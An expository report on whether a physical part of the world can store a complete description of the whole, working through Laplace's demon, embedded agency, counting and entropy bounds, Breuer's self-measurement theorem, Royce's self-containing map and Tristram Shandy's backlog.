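# Can part of the world hold a full description of the world? Information-capacity arguments and their limits

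## The question and the terms it needs

Information-capacity arguments concern how much a reasoner can know about a world that contains it. A person, computer or measuring instrument is a small part of the universe and can store records only in its own matter. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have concluded from this that no such reasoner can hold a complete description of the universe, but they disagree about how much this conclusion rules out. In this report, the *whole* is the world under discussion, the *part* is the physical subsystem that does the representing, and the *rest* is everything in the whole outside that part.

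The usual starting point is a passage by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), he imagined an intellect that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and that is "sufficiently vast" to analyse these data. It could describe the movements of the largest bodies and the lightest atom in a single formula. For such an intellect, Laplace wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon. Laplace adds that the human mind, despite its success in astronomy, will always remain infinitely far from this intellect, but he never says where the intellect is or what it consists of.

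The omission was harmless for Laplace's purpose, which was to show that chance is a name for ignorance. He held that a molecule of air follows a path as fixed as a planet's, and that the difference lies in what we know. Neil Lawrence, in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), even calls the demon a straw man that Laplace set up to explain why people need probability. Laplace also did not derive the intellect from physics. Marij van Strien argues in *On the origins and foundations of Laplacian determinism* (2014) that he had no proof that the equations of mechanics always have a unique solution, and that he relied on the philosophical principle that nothing happens without a cause. Because the intellect serves only to illustrate that principle, it can be anywhere, including outside the universe.

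Leibniz had come closer to the question of size in 1702, when he wrote that a finite mind could predict everything in a given period if the world consisted of finitely many atoms under mechanical laws. He thought that it did not, and that prediction therefore required an infinite mind. In that remark, he did not count the mind's own atoms among those it predicts. The Information Philosopher's *Laplace's Demon* raises the missing question in one line, asking where the demon would keep the information. If the demon keeps it in some part of the universe, this may lead to an infinite regress of storage.

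Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the problem its modern form in 2018, when they asked how an artificial agent could reason about an environment that contains it. In *Embedded World-Models*, they observe that an agent which models its environment in every detail must also model itself in every detail, and that such a self-model could be no smaller than the agent. "An agent can't fit inside its own head," they write. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), they contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from the outside. He can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she acts on, so she is smaller than it, and Demski and Garrabrant conclude that she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it.

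### The argument in premises

Their two statements take different routes to the same place. Emmy fails because she is small; the agent of 2018 fails because it has to describe itself. Put together, the argument runs:

1. The part is smaller than the whole.
2. A description needs storage, and the part has only itself to store it in.
3. The whole includes the part, so a full description of the whole also describes the part, together with whatever the part has stored.
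4. Therefore a full description of the whole does not fit in the part.

Premise 3 is hard to deny. If "the Universe" means all that there is, then we are in it simply because we exist, as the philosopher Jenann Ismael points out in *The Open Universe*. Someone who thinks that minds are not physical might reply that the material universe does not include the mind. To answer this, Ismael needs to assume only that the reasoner has a body and that its actions are among the things that happen, so a complete account of what happens has to cover what the reasoner does.

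For the argument to work, "smaller" in premise 1 must mean that the part has fewer possible states than the whole, not just less volume or weight. The *counting argument* is the claim that the part does have fewer possible states and therefore cannot have a different state for each state of the whole.

Premise 2 is the weak one. Every description needs some storage, but the amount need not grow with the thing described. For example, "a million switches, all up" fits on one line. The conclusion requires a further premise, that a full description of a thing takes as much storage as the thing itself could provide. Demski and Garrabrant already assume this when they describe a self-model "as big as" the agent. Whether that premise is true depends on what counts as a full description and what the reasoner wants the description for.

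### Four tasks

Laplace gave his demon several abilities in one sentence, and they are easy to confuse. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley and colleagues (2014) separate three. The demon can calculate arbitrarily fast, knows the true law by which the system changes, and can determine the system's true initial condition. Lawrence's division into laws, data and compute is much the same. Neither list includes storing the data once the demon has them, which is the ability the capacity argument is directed against. Adding storage gives four tasks: storing the present state, storing the laws, computing a future state, and learning the state by observation.

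A reasoner can manage some of these and fail at others. Frigg and colleagues imagine that the demon has two apprentices, who both compute without limit but have only noisy observations. The Senior Apprentice knows the true law, while the Freshman has a law that is slightly wrong.

The capacity argument directly addresses only the task of storing the present state. The counting argument, the regress of a description that has to contain itself, and the physical limits on how much information a region of space can hold all apply to this task. Compression is the main possible way around them.

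The laws take little room by comparison. In the example that Frigg and colleagues work through, the number of fish in a pond, the Freshman's whole law fits on one line:

$$r_{t+1} = 4r_t(1 - r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the fish population in week $t$ as a fraction of the most the pond could hold. Even a short law has to be exactly right. The pond's true law differs from the Freshman's by a small correction that never changes the result of a single step by more than 0.005. Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting values consistent with one true initial condition and ran them forward under both laws. After four weeks the two sets of forecasts still overlapped fairly well, but after eight they barely overlapped. So a reasoner may have ample room for the law and still hold one that misleads it, as the Freshman does, and more storage would not help.

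Computing a future state takes time and working memory on top of the stored data. Demski and Garrabrant allow, in the MIRI essay, that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the initial conditions and yet work out their consequences only very roughly. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that Emmy cannot store an accurate model, because such an agent does store one but cannot accurately compute what follows from it. Two difficulties are specific to this computation. The predictor has to simulate a universe from inside it, and the predictor is part of what it predicts. David Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) addresses the second difficulty with impossibility results that rest on the reasoning device being part of the universe it reasons about. According to Scientific American, Wolpert proved that in any such system there are quantities that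 no device inside it can ascertain. Chaos complicates the computation too, and it also increases the storage required, because a long prediction needs more digits of the starting state.

A predictor must first learn the state by observation, because an empty memory of any size is useless. Chaos also affects this task, because the Senior Apprentice's small errors grow. Quantum theory adds another difficulty. Vastola (2020) considers a demon inside the universe that has computed the universe's future wave function, the quantum description of its state. The demon cannot check the prediction without measuring, and the measurement disturbs the wave function it was meant to check.

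### A row of ten switches

A *state* is a complete specification of how a system is at one moment, at a stated level of detail. Laplace's inventory of forces and positions did not specify a state, because the equations of mechanics also require velocities. Frigg and colleagues call the set of a system's possible states its state space. A deterministic law is a rule that takes the state at one time and returns the state at a later time.

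A row of ten switches, each up or down, has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states if a state specifies only the position of each switch. If a state also specifies the arrangement of the atoms in the plastic, there are vastly more. A claim about the number of states is therefore meaningless until someone chooses a level of detail.

*Capacity* is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states a system can be in, measured in bits. For the row it is $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, explained in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) that a device with two stable positions, such as a relay, stores one bit, and that $N$ such devices store $N$ bits because together they have $2^N$ states. The logarithm makes capacities add when systems are combined, as people expect of storage. Two rows of switches have 1,024 × 1,024 joint states, so their capacity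 is 20 bits, twice that of one row.

*Entropy* is the average number of bits needed to name a state, given a probability distribution or a coarse description. If state $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

When all 1,024 states of the row are equally likely, the entropy is 10 bits, which equals the capacity and is the most it can be. If each switch is instead up nine times in ten, independently of the others, the entropy falls to about 4.7 bits, because a good code can give short names to the common patterns and long names to the rare ones. If a single lever moves all ten switches together, and up and down are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. The capacity is 10 bits in all three cases, provided the switches could still take the other positions.

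*Coarse-graining* means grouping many detailed states into one less detailed state. For example, an observer might record only how many of the ten switches are up. There are then 11 possible records instead of 1,024, and four switches are enough to store any one of them. The group "ten up" contains a single state, so that record identifies the state exactly, but "five up" contains 252 states, so an observer with that record still lacks about 8 bits. If all 1,024 states are equally likely, the count supplies on average about 2.7 of the 10 bits needed to identify the state.

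A quantity that varies continuously has a finite capacity only if we group its values. The fish population in the pond can take any value between 0 and 1, which gives infinitely many states. Frigg and colleagues divided this interval into 32 bins to compare their forecasts. With 32 bins, the pond has a capacity of 5 bits.

### Capacity and the information in the actual state

A system's information capacity depends on how many states it could be in. Describing the state it is actually in can take far less information. A row of a million switches has a capacity of a million bits, however the switches are set. If all of them are up, the four words "all switches are up" describe the state completely.

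Shannon counted possibilities because a communication system has to work for every message a sender might select, and its designer cannot know which one will come. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Peter Grünwald and Paul Vitányi, 2004) compares this approach with that of Andrei Kolmogorov, who wanted a measure for a single object and used the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it (its Kolmogorov complexity). The two measures can differ greatly. A source that emits only two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, yet each message may be so irregular that only a very long program could output it. Kolmogorov was content to apply the probabilistic measure to a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but did not see how to apply it to a novel. The universe is more like the novel, because there is only one and we have no others from which to take frequencies.

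The ten switches show how the difference affects the argument. Let the part be the four switches on the left, which have 16 possible states, and the whole be the full row, which has 1,024. Suppose "four up" in the part means "all ten are up". If all ten are up, the part holds a complete and true description of the row, including itself. Premises 1 to 3 are then all true of this row, but the conclusion is false.

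Then somebody flips the seventh switch down. The part has not changed, so under the same rule it still means that all ten switches are up, which is now false. Each of the part's 16 patterns has one meaning, so the part can correctly describe at most 16 of the 1,024 possible rows.

"A full description does not fit" can therefore mean two things. It can mean that the part cannot hold a distinct description for each state the whole might be in, which the counting argument proves for any finite system whose part has fewer states than the whole. It can also mean that the part cannot hold a description of the state the whole is actually in. This second claim needs the further premise that the actual state has no description short enough to fit in the part. The difference in size does not establish that premise, because a sufficiently regular world would have a short enough description.

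Which reading matters depends on what the reasoner has to do. A reasoner that must learn by observation which world it is in has to be ready for many possibilities, like Shannon's designer. Standard Bayesian reasoning needs even more room, because it starts from a collection of candidate worlds and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. This is why Alexei needs every possible game in his head. Many guarantees of Bayesian reasoning also assume that the true world is in the collection (the assumption of realizability). A reasoner that somehow began with the right rule would need room only for a description of the one actual state. But it could not confirm the rule by looking inward, because the four switches on the left are up whether the seventh is up or down.

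## Why a part has too few states to match the whole

The limit of 16 rows out of 1,024 is one case of a general bound. Suppose the part has a capacity of $n$ bits, the rest has a capacity of $m$ bits, and every state of the part can occur with every state of the rest. The part then has $2^n$ states and the whole has $2^n \times 2^m = 2^{n+m}$. A *full encoding* is a fixed rule by which the state of the part determines the exact state of the whole. The rule assigns one state of the whole to each state of the part, so it can cover at most $2^n$ states of the whole. Even if the rest is a single switch, the whole has twice that many states, and the rule leaves out at least half of them. Mathematicians call this the pigeonhole principle, because with more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole.

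From here on, a *world* is one complete state of the whole. The fraction of worlds that a rule can describe correctly is at most

$$\frac{2^n}{2^{n+m}} = 2^{-m}$$

For example, a part of the world might have one switch and the rest of the world two. Three digits then give the state of the whole, with the part's switch first, 0 for down and 1 for up. Under one possible rule, the part's state 0 stands for the whole being in state 000, and 1 stands for 111.

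| State of the part | Worlds in which it occurs | Meaning under the rule | Worlds in which that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 001, 010, 011 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 111 | 111 |

The rule is right in two of the eight worlds, a fraction of $2^{-2}$. A different rule could pick 010 and 101 instead, but it would still be right in only one world from each row. A rule in which 0 meant 100 would do worse, because the part's switch is up in world 100, so the description would be false whenever it appeared.

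The bound depends only on $m$, the number of switches in the rest. If the rest has two switches, even a part with a thousand switches is right in at most a quarter of the worlds, because every switch added to the part also adds one to the whole. If the rest has a hundred switches, the fraction is about one in $10^{30}$. Choosing the rule at random does not help, because the average over several rules cannot exceed the best of them. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) reach a related conclusion in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*. Using a generic model of physical interactions, they prove a theorem that severely restricts self-observation and self-representation. Adding capabilities to a supervising component of the system does not lift the restriction.

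The count assumes that the part and the rest can vary independently. If a lever moves all three switches together, only two of the eight worlds are possible, and the table's rule is right in both. In general, a full encoding exists exactly when the part is in a different state in each permitted world, so there can be at most $2^n$ permitted worlds. If the laws of nature made the state of the part determine the state of the rest, the counting argument would not apply.

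### Every possible world and the actual one

The proof limits how many worlds a rule can get right, but not which ones. Although every rule is wrong in some world, there is no world in which all rules are wrong. For example, if the actual world is 010, a rule that takes 0 to mean 010 is right. The proof therefore leaves open whether the part is right in the actual world.

Even a part with no switches can be right in this sense. If we take it to mean 010, it is right in one world out of eight. Sven Aerts, in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, rejects this as a standard for observation because an observer stuck on "yes" would be right in perhaps half of all cases without observing anything. He therefore counts an observation as perfect only if the observer would have given the right answer whatever state the observed system was in. The counting proof shows that no part with fewer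 states than the whole can meet this standard.

The proof also doesn't count the storage the reasoner needs for the rule. If whoever knows that 0 means 010 is inside the world too, that knowledge takes up storage. Choosing the rule after seeing the world only moves the information from the part's switches into the rule. A reasoner that has to store its own rule cannot beat the $2^{-m}$ bound and will usually fall short of it.

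### When some worlds are likelier than others

Counting worlds can badly understate how often a part will be right. Suppose each switch in the earlier row of ten is up nine times in ten, independently of the others. The part is the four switches on the left, and the rule is to take those four as they are and assume the other six are up. This rule is right in only 16 of the 1,024 worlds, but those include some of the most likely ones, so its chance of being right is $0.9^6$, or about 53 per cent.

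A version of the argument that takes account of probabilities uses *mutual information*. This is the number of bits by which learning the state of one system lowers, on average, the entropy of another. Write $P$ for the state of the part, $W$ for the state of the whole, and $H(W \mid P)$ for the entropy of the whole that remains, on average, once somebody knows the part. Then

$$I(P;W) = H(W) - H(W \mid P) = H(P) \leq n$$

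The state of the whole determines the state of the part, so knowing the whole removes all of the part's entropy, $H(P)$. Mutual information is symmetric, so the part carries $H(P)$ bits about the whole. This cannot exceed the part's capacity of $n$ bits, so knowing the part leaves at least $H(W) - n$ bits about the whole unknown.

When the eight worlds in the table are equally likely, the whole has 3 bits of entropy, of which the part supplies 1 and leaves 2. When the lever joins the switches and its two positions are equally likely, the whole has 1 bit, and the part supplies all of it. The row of ten switches falls in between, with 4.7 bits, of which the four switches on the left supply about 1.9 and leave about 2.8. A part may therefore have far too few states to match every possible world and still carry much of the information in a world that is usually in one of a few states.

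### Breuer's theorem on self-measurement

Thomas Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. His theorem does not require a count of states. It requires only an assumption called proper inclusion, which is that at least two different states of the whole leave the observer in the same state. The core of the proof fits in four steps:

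1. Write $R(s)$ for the state of the observer when the whole is in state $s$.
2. By proper inclusion, there are two different states $s$ and $s'$ for which $R(s) = R(s')$.
3. The observer's conclusion about the whole depends only on the observer's own state, so it is the same in $s$ as in $s'$.
4. If the conclusion is that the whole is in $s$, it is false in $s'$. If the conclusion allows for both, the observer has not told them apart.

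When the part and the rest vary independently, $2^m$ different worlds share each state of the part, so proper inclusion holds by a wide margin. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that, in the classical case, this is because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (independent ways in which it can vary) than the system around it.

Breuer claims the result for classical and quantum systems, whether deterministic or stochastic. Chance makes no difference because the proof concerns a single moment and doesn't use the law for how states change over time. The quantum case is harder because step 1 assumes that the state of the whole fixes a state of the observer. In quantum theory, the whole can have a complete description, called a pure state, while its parts have no pure states of their own. *On the Physical Interpretation of Partial Traces* concludes that if only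 pure states count, no map from states of the whole to states of the part can exist. Breuer instead gave the observer a reduced state, which contains the probabilities for every measurement on the observer alone. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* accepts the theorem for quantum measurements but disputes this choice. It argues that the observer's individual states can differ even when the reduced states are the same, so the observer can tell some of Breuer's pairs apart from inside. This dispute concerns which states look alike to a quantum observer and does not affect steps 3 and 4.

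In *The Measurement Problem Is the "Measurement" Problem*, Hansen and Wolf (2018) raise a more philosophical objection to arguments that assign an observer a formal state and then have the observer try to access it. They doubt that any formal language can exhaustively represent what an observer experiences. If they are right, a theorem like Breuer's limits the records in an observer's body but may not limit the observer's experience. The capacity argument is compatible with that restriction because it is about records.

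The theorem allows a part's description of the whole to be accurate in some worlds, as the table's is in world 000. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) therefore goes too far when it quotes Breuer's result and concludes that observations of a system containing the observer "would always be inaccurate". Its claim that some uncertainty would remain is better supported, since the part's switch would be in the same position in three other worlds.

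In relational quantum mechanics, an interpretation on which facts hold only relative to some physical system, one principle is that a system cannot measure itself. *Relational Quantum Mechanics and Contextuality* (Robson, 2023) reports that Carlo Rovelli, who founded the interpretation, thinks this follows from certain impossibility theorems, while others deny that the theorems apply. Robson avoids the dispute by adopting the principle as an axiom. Inferring the principle from Breuer's theorem alone would be a related overstatement. The part in the table cannot distinguish 000 from 001, but it does distinguish both from 111.

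Aerts tries to prove that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. He supposes that an observer perfectly observes one of its own yes-or-no properties, then asks it whether it is a perfect observer of that property. He argues that there must be a state in which the observer correctly answers "no". But then it has just observed perfectly, so it should have answered "yes", a contradiction Aerts compares to the liar paradox. The argument appears to have a gap, because he infers that the observer must be imperfect in some state from the fact that it can test for imperfection, and an observer could test for a defect without ever having it. Breuer's proof does not use this inference. Aerts himself concludes only that real observers can observe many properties perfectly with a high probability of success, but cannot observe whether they did so.

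### Whether an agent fits inside its own head

A fully detailed self-model would be as big as the agent, which is why MIRI said that an agent cannot fit inside its own head. But a self-model of that size does fit if the agent serves as its own model, just as a row of four switches is a perfect record of its own settings. In the table, the rule treats the part's switch as a record of its own setting, so it describes the part correctly in all eight worlds. All six of its failures are mistakes about the rest of the world.

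The slogan is correct about a self-model kept in a separate memory. If an agent has $n$ bits and $k$ of them are its memory, the memory is a part of the agent and the same bound applies, so the memory can correctly describe the agent in at most a fraction $2^{-(n-k)}$ of the agent's states. Agents usually want a self-model of this kind because, to plan, they have to consult the model and try out changes to it, which they cannot do if the model is just their own current state.

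Representing itself by being itself costs the part nothing, but if its state varies independently of the rest, it then has no room for anything else. With $R$ for the state of the rest, the trade-off is exact:

$$H(P) = I(P;R) + H(P \mid R)$$

Here $I(P;R)$ is the information the part carries about the rest, and $H(P \mid R)$ is the variation in the part that is unrelated to the rest. The two add up to the part's entropy, which is at most $n$ bits. If 3 bits of a 10-bit part vary independently of the rest, the part can carry at most 7 bits of information about the rest.

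A switch that copies a switch in the rest records both that switch and, trivially, itself. Suppose the part and the rest have two switches each, and the part sets its switches to match the other two. However the rest was set, the part now correctly describes all four switches, including its own. The bound still holds, because only 4 of the 16 possible worlds have matching halves, and the copying has moved the row into one of them. So counting does not rule out that a reasoner with at least as many bits as everything else put together could learn the exact state of the whole. If it had exactly as many, though, it would have no bits left to do anything with that knowledge.

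When $n$ is less than $m$, copying can succeed for at most a fraction $2^{n-m}$ of the states of the rest. For a person or a computer, the rest is so much larger that this fraction is practically zero. Their difficulty comes entirely from the size of the rest, and they would face the same bounds even if they left themselves out of the description.

### Infinite systems

The argument so far has used only finite numbers. In an infinite system, a part can be as large as the whole. The even numbers are only some of the whole numbers, yet we can pair the two collections with nothing left over, matching 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6, and so on. The same is true if the whole is an endless row of switches and the part is every millionth switch. The first switch of the part can copy the first switch of the rest, the second can copy the second, and so on, so the part can hold a complete copy of the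 rest, and with it a complete description of the whole. The philosopher Josiah Royce's map of England, which contains a map of itself without end, relies on the same property of infinite collections.

Breuer's theorem still applies to the endless row of switches. If one switch in the rest can flip while the part stays as it is, then two worlds contain the part in the same state, and no rule for inferring the world's state from the part's is right in both. But the infinite part is not too small. It can record every state of the rest, which a finite part with fewer switches than the rest cannot do.

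Bertrand Russell illustrated a strange feature of such copying with Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel. As Svozil recounts in *Physical Unknowables*, Shandy finds that writing the story of his life takes far longer than living it. Russell supposed that Shandy lives for ever and needs a year to write up each day. He writes up the first day in the first year, the second day in the second year, and so on, so he eventually reaches every day. But at any time he has covered only about one in 365 of the days he has lived, and the backlog keeps growing. The switches behave in the same way. Each copy is about a million times as far along the row as its original, so any long stretch measured from the start contains copies of only about a millionth of its own switches, and the copying never finishes if signals have a top speed.

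A part of limited size can also have infinitely many states if something in it varies continuously. A dial whose position is an exact number can store two other exact numbers by alternating their digits, so that 0.31… and 0.75… become 0.3715…. Extending this method to more numbers would let one dial record the position of every particle in a finite universe. But the method requires unlimited precision. If nobody can read the dial beyond six decimal places, it has a million distinguishable positions and a capacity of about 20 bits. *Bounded information as a foundation for quantum theory* (2025) assumes that a measurement yields only a finite amount of information, so nobody can measure the exact state of a system with infinitely many states, because doing so would yield an unbounded amount.

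The counting argument therefore needs the part to have a finite capacity, but the whole can be infinite. For a reasoner in a bounded region, a limit on density would be enough to make $n$ finite, because the region could then have only finitely many distinguishable states. An infinite universe around such a reasoner makes its position worse, because $m$ then has no upper limit and $2^{-m}$ falls towards zero. The limit on density has to come from physics, because arithmetic cannot establish it.

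## Maps that contain themselves and the regress they start

Premise 3 raises another difficulty besides the shortage of states. A description of everything the part has stored must include a description of itself, which must include another, and so on, apparently without end.

### Royce's map of England

In the best-known version of this regress, Josiah Royce (1899) supposes that somebody levels a patch of English ground and draws on it a map of England that is exact down to the smallest detail (*Supplementary Essay* to *The World and the Individual*). The patch is part of England, so the map must show the patch with the map on it. That smaller map must show the patch again, with a still smaller map, and so on. If the series ended in a map with no further map inside it, the original map would not be exact. Royce admits that nobody could build such a map and that the space it occupied would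 have to be infinitely divisible.

Royce used the map to answer the British philosopher F. H. Bradley, not to show that self-description is impossible. Bradley took endless regresses as a sign that an idea contradicts itself and describes only appearances. Royce replied that a single plan, to draw an exact map of England inside England, determines every map in the series, so anyone who understands the plan also understands why the series has no end. He relied on the mathematician Richard Dedekind, who had defined an infinite collection as one that pairs off exactly with a part of itself, as the whole numbers do with the even ones. An exact map pairs every detail of England with a detail of the patch the map covers, so an England that contained one would be infinite in Dedekind's sense.

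Royce then concluded that reality itself is infinite in this way. His argument concerns the Absolute. Peters (2008) explains in *Resemblance made absolutely exact* that the Absolute served philosophers of the period as a counterpart of God that guaranteed order in the universe. Royce argued that whatever is true of the Absolute must be something it experiences. This includes the fact that it has the experience, so it contains a complete image of itself. Critics since Aristotle had objected that a real infinite collection is impossible because nobody could finish counting it. Later in his *Supplementary Essay*, Royce agreed that no count, "in God or in man", ever exhausts the series, but he held that the whole series can be present to the Absolute all at once.

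The map argument is sound, but its conclusion is conditional. If England contains an exact map of itself, then England has infinitely many details, so a finite England contains no such map. This is the pigeonhole principle again, applied to details instead of states. To conclude that reality is infinite, Royce needs an experience that includes everything, and the map is no evidence for that. He also concedes that our own mental life does not contain the complete series from one instant to the next.

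The regress arises only if the map is a picture, with a separate detail for each detail of England. The four switches that correctly described the whole row of ten, themselves included, contained no smaller row. Royce mentions two kinds of self-representation that can stop. A summary map, in which one stroke stands for many things, does not have to show itself. A finite system can also represent itself exactly if the whole system serves as the representation. For example, in a system of four elements, *b* can stand for *a*, *c* for *b*, *d* for *c*, and *a* for *d*.

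A full-scale map contains no reduced copies of itself, so it starts no regress, but it is as large as the country and cannot be a small part of it. Lewis Carroll joked about such a map in an 1893 novel. A traveller says that his country's map-makers worked their way up to a scale of a mile to the mile, but the farmers objected that the map would shut out the sunlight, so the people now use the country as its own map. Borges, in *Of Exactitude in Science*, describes an empire whose map coincides with it point for point, until later generations find the map cumbersome and abandon it to the weather. Borges also knew Royce's map. According to Peters, he first came across it in a book by Bertrand Russell around 1921 and published a much shortened version in 1949.

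### The point that lies on its own image

Royce remarked that the maps within maps would cluster around a point whose position could be calculated exactly. To see why, let $f$ be the rule that takes each place $x$ in the country to the spot on the ground where the map shows it. If the map's scale is $k$, then for any two places

$$|f(x) - f(y)| = k\,|x - y|, \qquad k < 1$$

Stefan Banach proved the *contraction-mapping theorem* in 1922. If a space has no missing points, and a rule $f$ shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor and never leads out of the space, then there is exactly one point $p$ for which $f(p) = p$. If the country has width $L$, the first map has width $kL$, the copy on it has width $k^2L$, and the $n$th map in the series has width $k^nL$. Each map lies inside the one before, and the widths shrink towards zero, so only one point, $p$, lies in all of them. There cannot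 be two points that $f$ leaves in place, because $f$ would have to keep the distance between them unchanged and also multiply it by $k$, which is possible only if the distance is zero. The point $p$ lies exactly on its own image, like an ideal "you are here" mark, and it exists even if the map-maker rotates the map.

Suppose the country is 1,000 km across and the map is 10 m across, so that $k = 10^{-5}$. If the map's western edge is 400 km from the western border, the distance of $p$ from that border satisfies $p = 400\text{ km} + kp$. Therefore

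$$p = \frac{400\text{ km}}{1 - 10^{-5}} = 400\text{ km} + 4\text{ m} + 0.04\text{ mm} + 0.4\text{ nm} + \dots$$

The first term is the step to the edge of the map, the second is the step from there to the edge of the copy on the map, the third is the step from there to the edge of the copy on that copy, and so on. The regress never ends, but the steps add up to a definite position.

The series also stops on real ground. The map is 10 m across, the copy on it is 0.1 mm, and the copy on that is 1 nm, only a few atoms wide. The next copy would have to be $10^{-14}$ m across, thousands of times smaller than an atom.

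Printing stops it sooner. If the smallest dot the map-maker can draw is 0.1 mm wide, each dot stands for a square of ground 10 m on a side. The whole map therefore appears on itself as a single dot, and a dot has no room for another map. In general, if the smallest dot has width $r$, the number of maps at least one dot wide, counting the first, is the largest whole number $n$ for which

$$n \leq \frac{\log(L/r)}{\log(1/k)}$$

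This gives two maps for dots of 0.1 mm. Dots a million times finer, about the size of an atom, would add only one more map. A map of finite resolution therefore has a finite regress, usually a very short one.

The map's image of itself also takes up only one of the map's $10^{10}$ dots. Showing the entire country down to 0.1 mm would take $10^{20}$ dots, ten billion times as many as the map has, and leaving out the map's own image would free only one. For an exact map, the endless series of copies can be specified even more compactly in words. The one-line note "a copy of this map goes here" is enough, which is also why self-inclusion adds only a constant to the length of a compressed description.

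### Tristram Shandy's backlog

The regress in time behaves differently. Tristram Shandy, who takes a year to write up a day, has 364 more days to write about at the end of his first year of writing than when he began. After $t$ days at this rate, his backlog is

$$t - \frac{t}{365} = \frac{364}{365}\,t$$

He finishes recording the $n$th day at the end of the $n$th year, $364n$ days after it happened. The delay is almost ten years for his tenth day and about 3,640 years for his tenth birthday.

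Shandy falls behind because of his speed, and the fact that his life includes the writing is not enough to cause a backlog. Consider a diarist who needs one hour to write up a day of 24 hours and also wants to record the writing. At the same rate, the hour of writing takes another 2.5 minutes to record, those minutes take about 6 seconds, and so on. The total is 24/23 of an hour, or about 1 hour, 2 minutes and 37 seconds. If recording takes $c$ times as long as the events, the total time, as a multiple of the time the events took, is

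$$c + c^2 + c^3 + \dots = \frac{c}{1-c} \quad \text{for } c < 1$$

The sum has no limit when $c \geq 1$, as in Shandy's case, where $c$ is 365. Royce's maps shrink at each step, like the diarist's extra entries.

In *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903), Russell concludes that an immortal Shandy would leave no day unwritten. Shandy's book is still never up to date, which some raise as an objection, though Russell did not deny it. Shandy eventually writes up each day, but at no time has he written up all of them. Russell's argument therefore does not help a reasoner who needs a complete description at a particular time.

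Another objection, from the Aristotelian tradition, is that an endless life is never a finished collection of days, so the days and the years are never all there to pair off. Royce replied that they can all be present to the Absolute at once. Even if he is right, that doesn't help Shandy, who is inside time and at every moment has lived only finitely many days.

The philosopher William Lane Craig reversed the story to argue against an infinite past, asking what would happen if Shandy had always been writing. Suppose Shandy writes up the days in order, one a year, and this year he is writing about a day $d$ days ago. Then $k$ years ago he was writing about a day that is now $d + k$ days in the past. But $k$ years ago is $365k$ days ago, so if $364k$ is greater than $d$, he was writing about a day that had not yet happened. So if he writes only about the past, he cannot have kept to this schedule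 forever. This rules out the schedule but not necessarily an infinite past, and it doesn't affect Russell's argument, because Russell's Shandy has a first day.

### A machine that records itself

Karl Popper used the story in two papers of 1950, which Svozil describes as almost forgotten. Popper wanted to refute the idea that if the laws of physics are deterministic, a predictor inside the world could in principle predict every event. In place of Shandy, he considered a calculating machine. For a machine that tries to keep an up-to-date record of itself, the argument runs as follows:

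1. To predict its own future, the machine needs a complete description of its present state.
2. To produce this description, the machine has to read and write, which are physical operations.
3. Each new entry changes the machine's memory and therefore its state.
4. When the machine has finished an entry, the record describes an earlier state. Another entry would correct this but would change the state again.

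The machine is therefore always at least one entry behind. If it needs several steps to record one, the lag grows, as Shandy's does. A machine that takes ten steps to record each one has recorded only 100 steps after taking 1,000, so it is 900 behind.

This argument works against a machine that records every step separately, but a machine can describe itself in other ways. In the earlier example, two switches copied the other two, and each copy also recorded its own setting, so no further entry was needed. Similarly, a machine that records by a fixed routine can describe that routine once, and the description covers all the entries still to come. The lag is therefore unavoidable only if the machine's own activity is too irregular for such a shortcut. Popper's conclusion that a predictor may be unable to predict itself has other support, including the problem that a prediction can change what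 it predicts.

A complete self-description would not guarantee fast predictions either. Calude, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, suppose that a universal computer, which can run any program, could reproduce the result of every computation in less time than the original took. It could then beat even the fastest of its own programs that produce a given result, which is a contradiction. The computer therefore cannot outrun all of its own computations, even with a complete description of itself. The same limit applies to simulations inside simulations.

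### Descriptions from outside and from self-inspection

Calude, Svozil and colleagues take a distinction from the work of John von Neumann, who studied machines that build copies of themselves. They define a self-description as an algorithm with which a system can simulate itself. It is "passive" if an outside agent supplies it and "active" if the system obtains it by inspecting itself. No finite system can contain itself as a proper part, but they hold that it can contain a passive description of itself.

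Von Neumann's design avoids the regress. His machine carries a blueprint, an idea that Calude and colleagues trace to DNA. The blueprint describes everything in the machine except itself. To reproduce, the machine follows the blueprint to build a new machine. It then copies the blueprint symbol by symbol, without interpreting it, and attaches the copy. The new machine is complete, and no blueprint had to contain a smaller one. Royce's map-maker could do the same by drawing everything except the map and adding a note about where to put a copy of the map.

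Self-inspection is harder, and Calude and colleagues give two reasons. One is *computational complementarity*, which means that finding out one thing about a machine can destroy the evidence for another. For example, a box might have two hidden switches and two buttons. Each button displays the setting of a different switch, but pressing either one resets both switches. Someone who has only the buttons can learn either original setting but not both, whereas the person who set the switches can report both. The other reason is that no algorithm can infer the correct rule from behaviour in every case, because any finite record of behaviour is compatible with many rules. Both limits apply to inspection in general, and a particular machine may escape them. If the buttons didn't reset the switches, for example, pressing both would reveal both settings.

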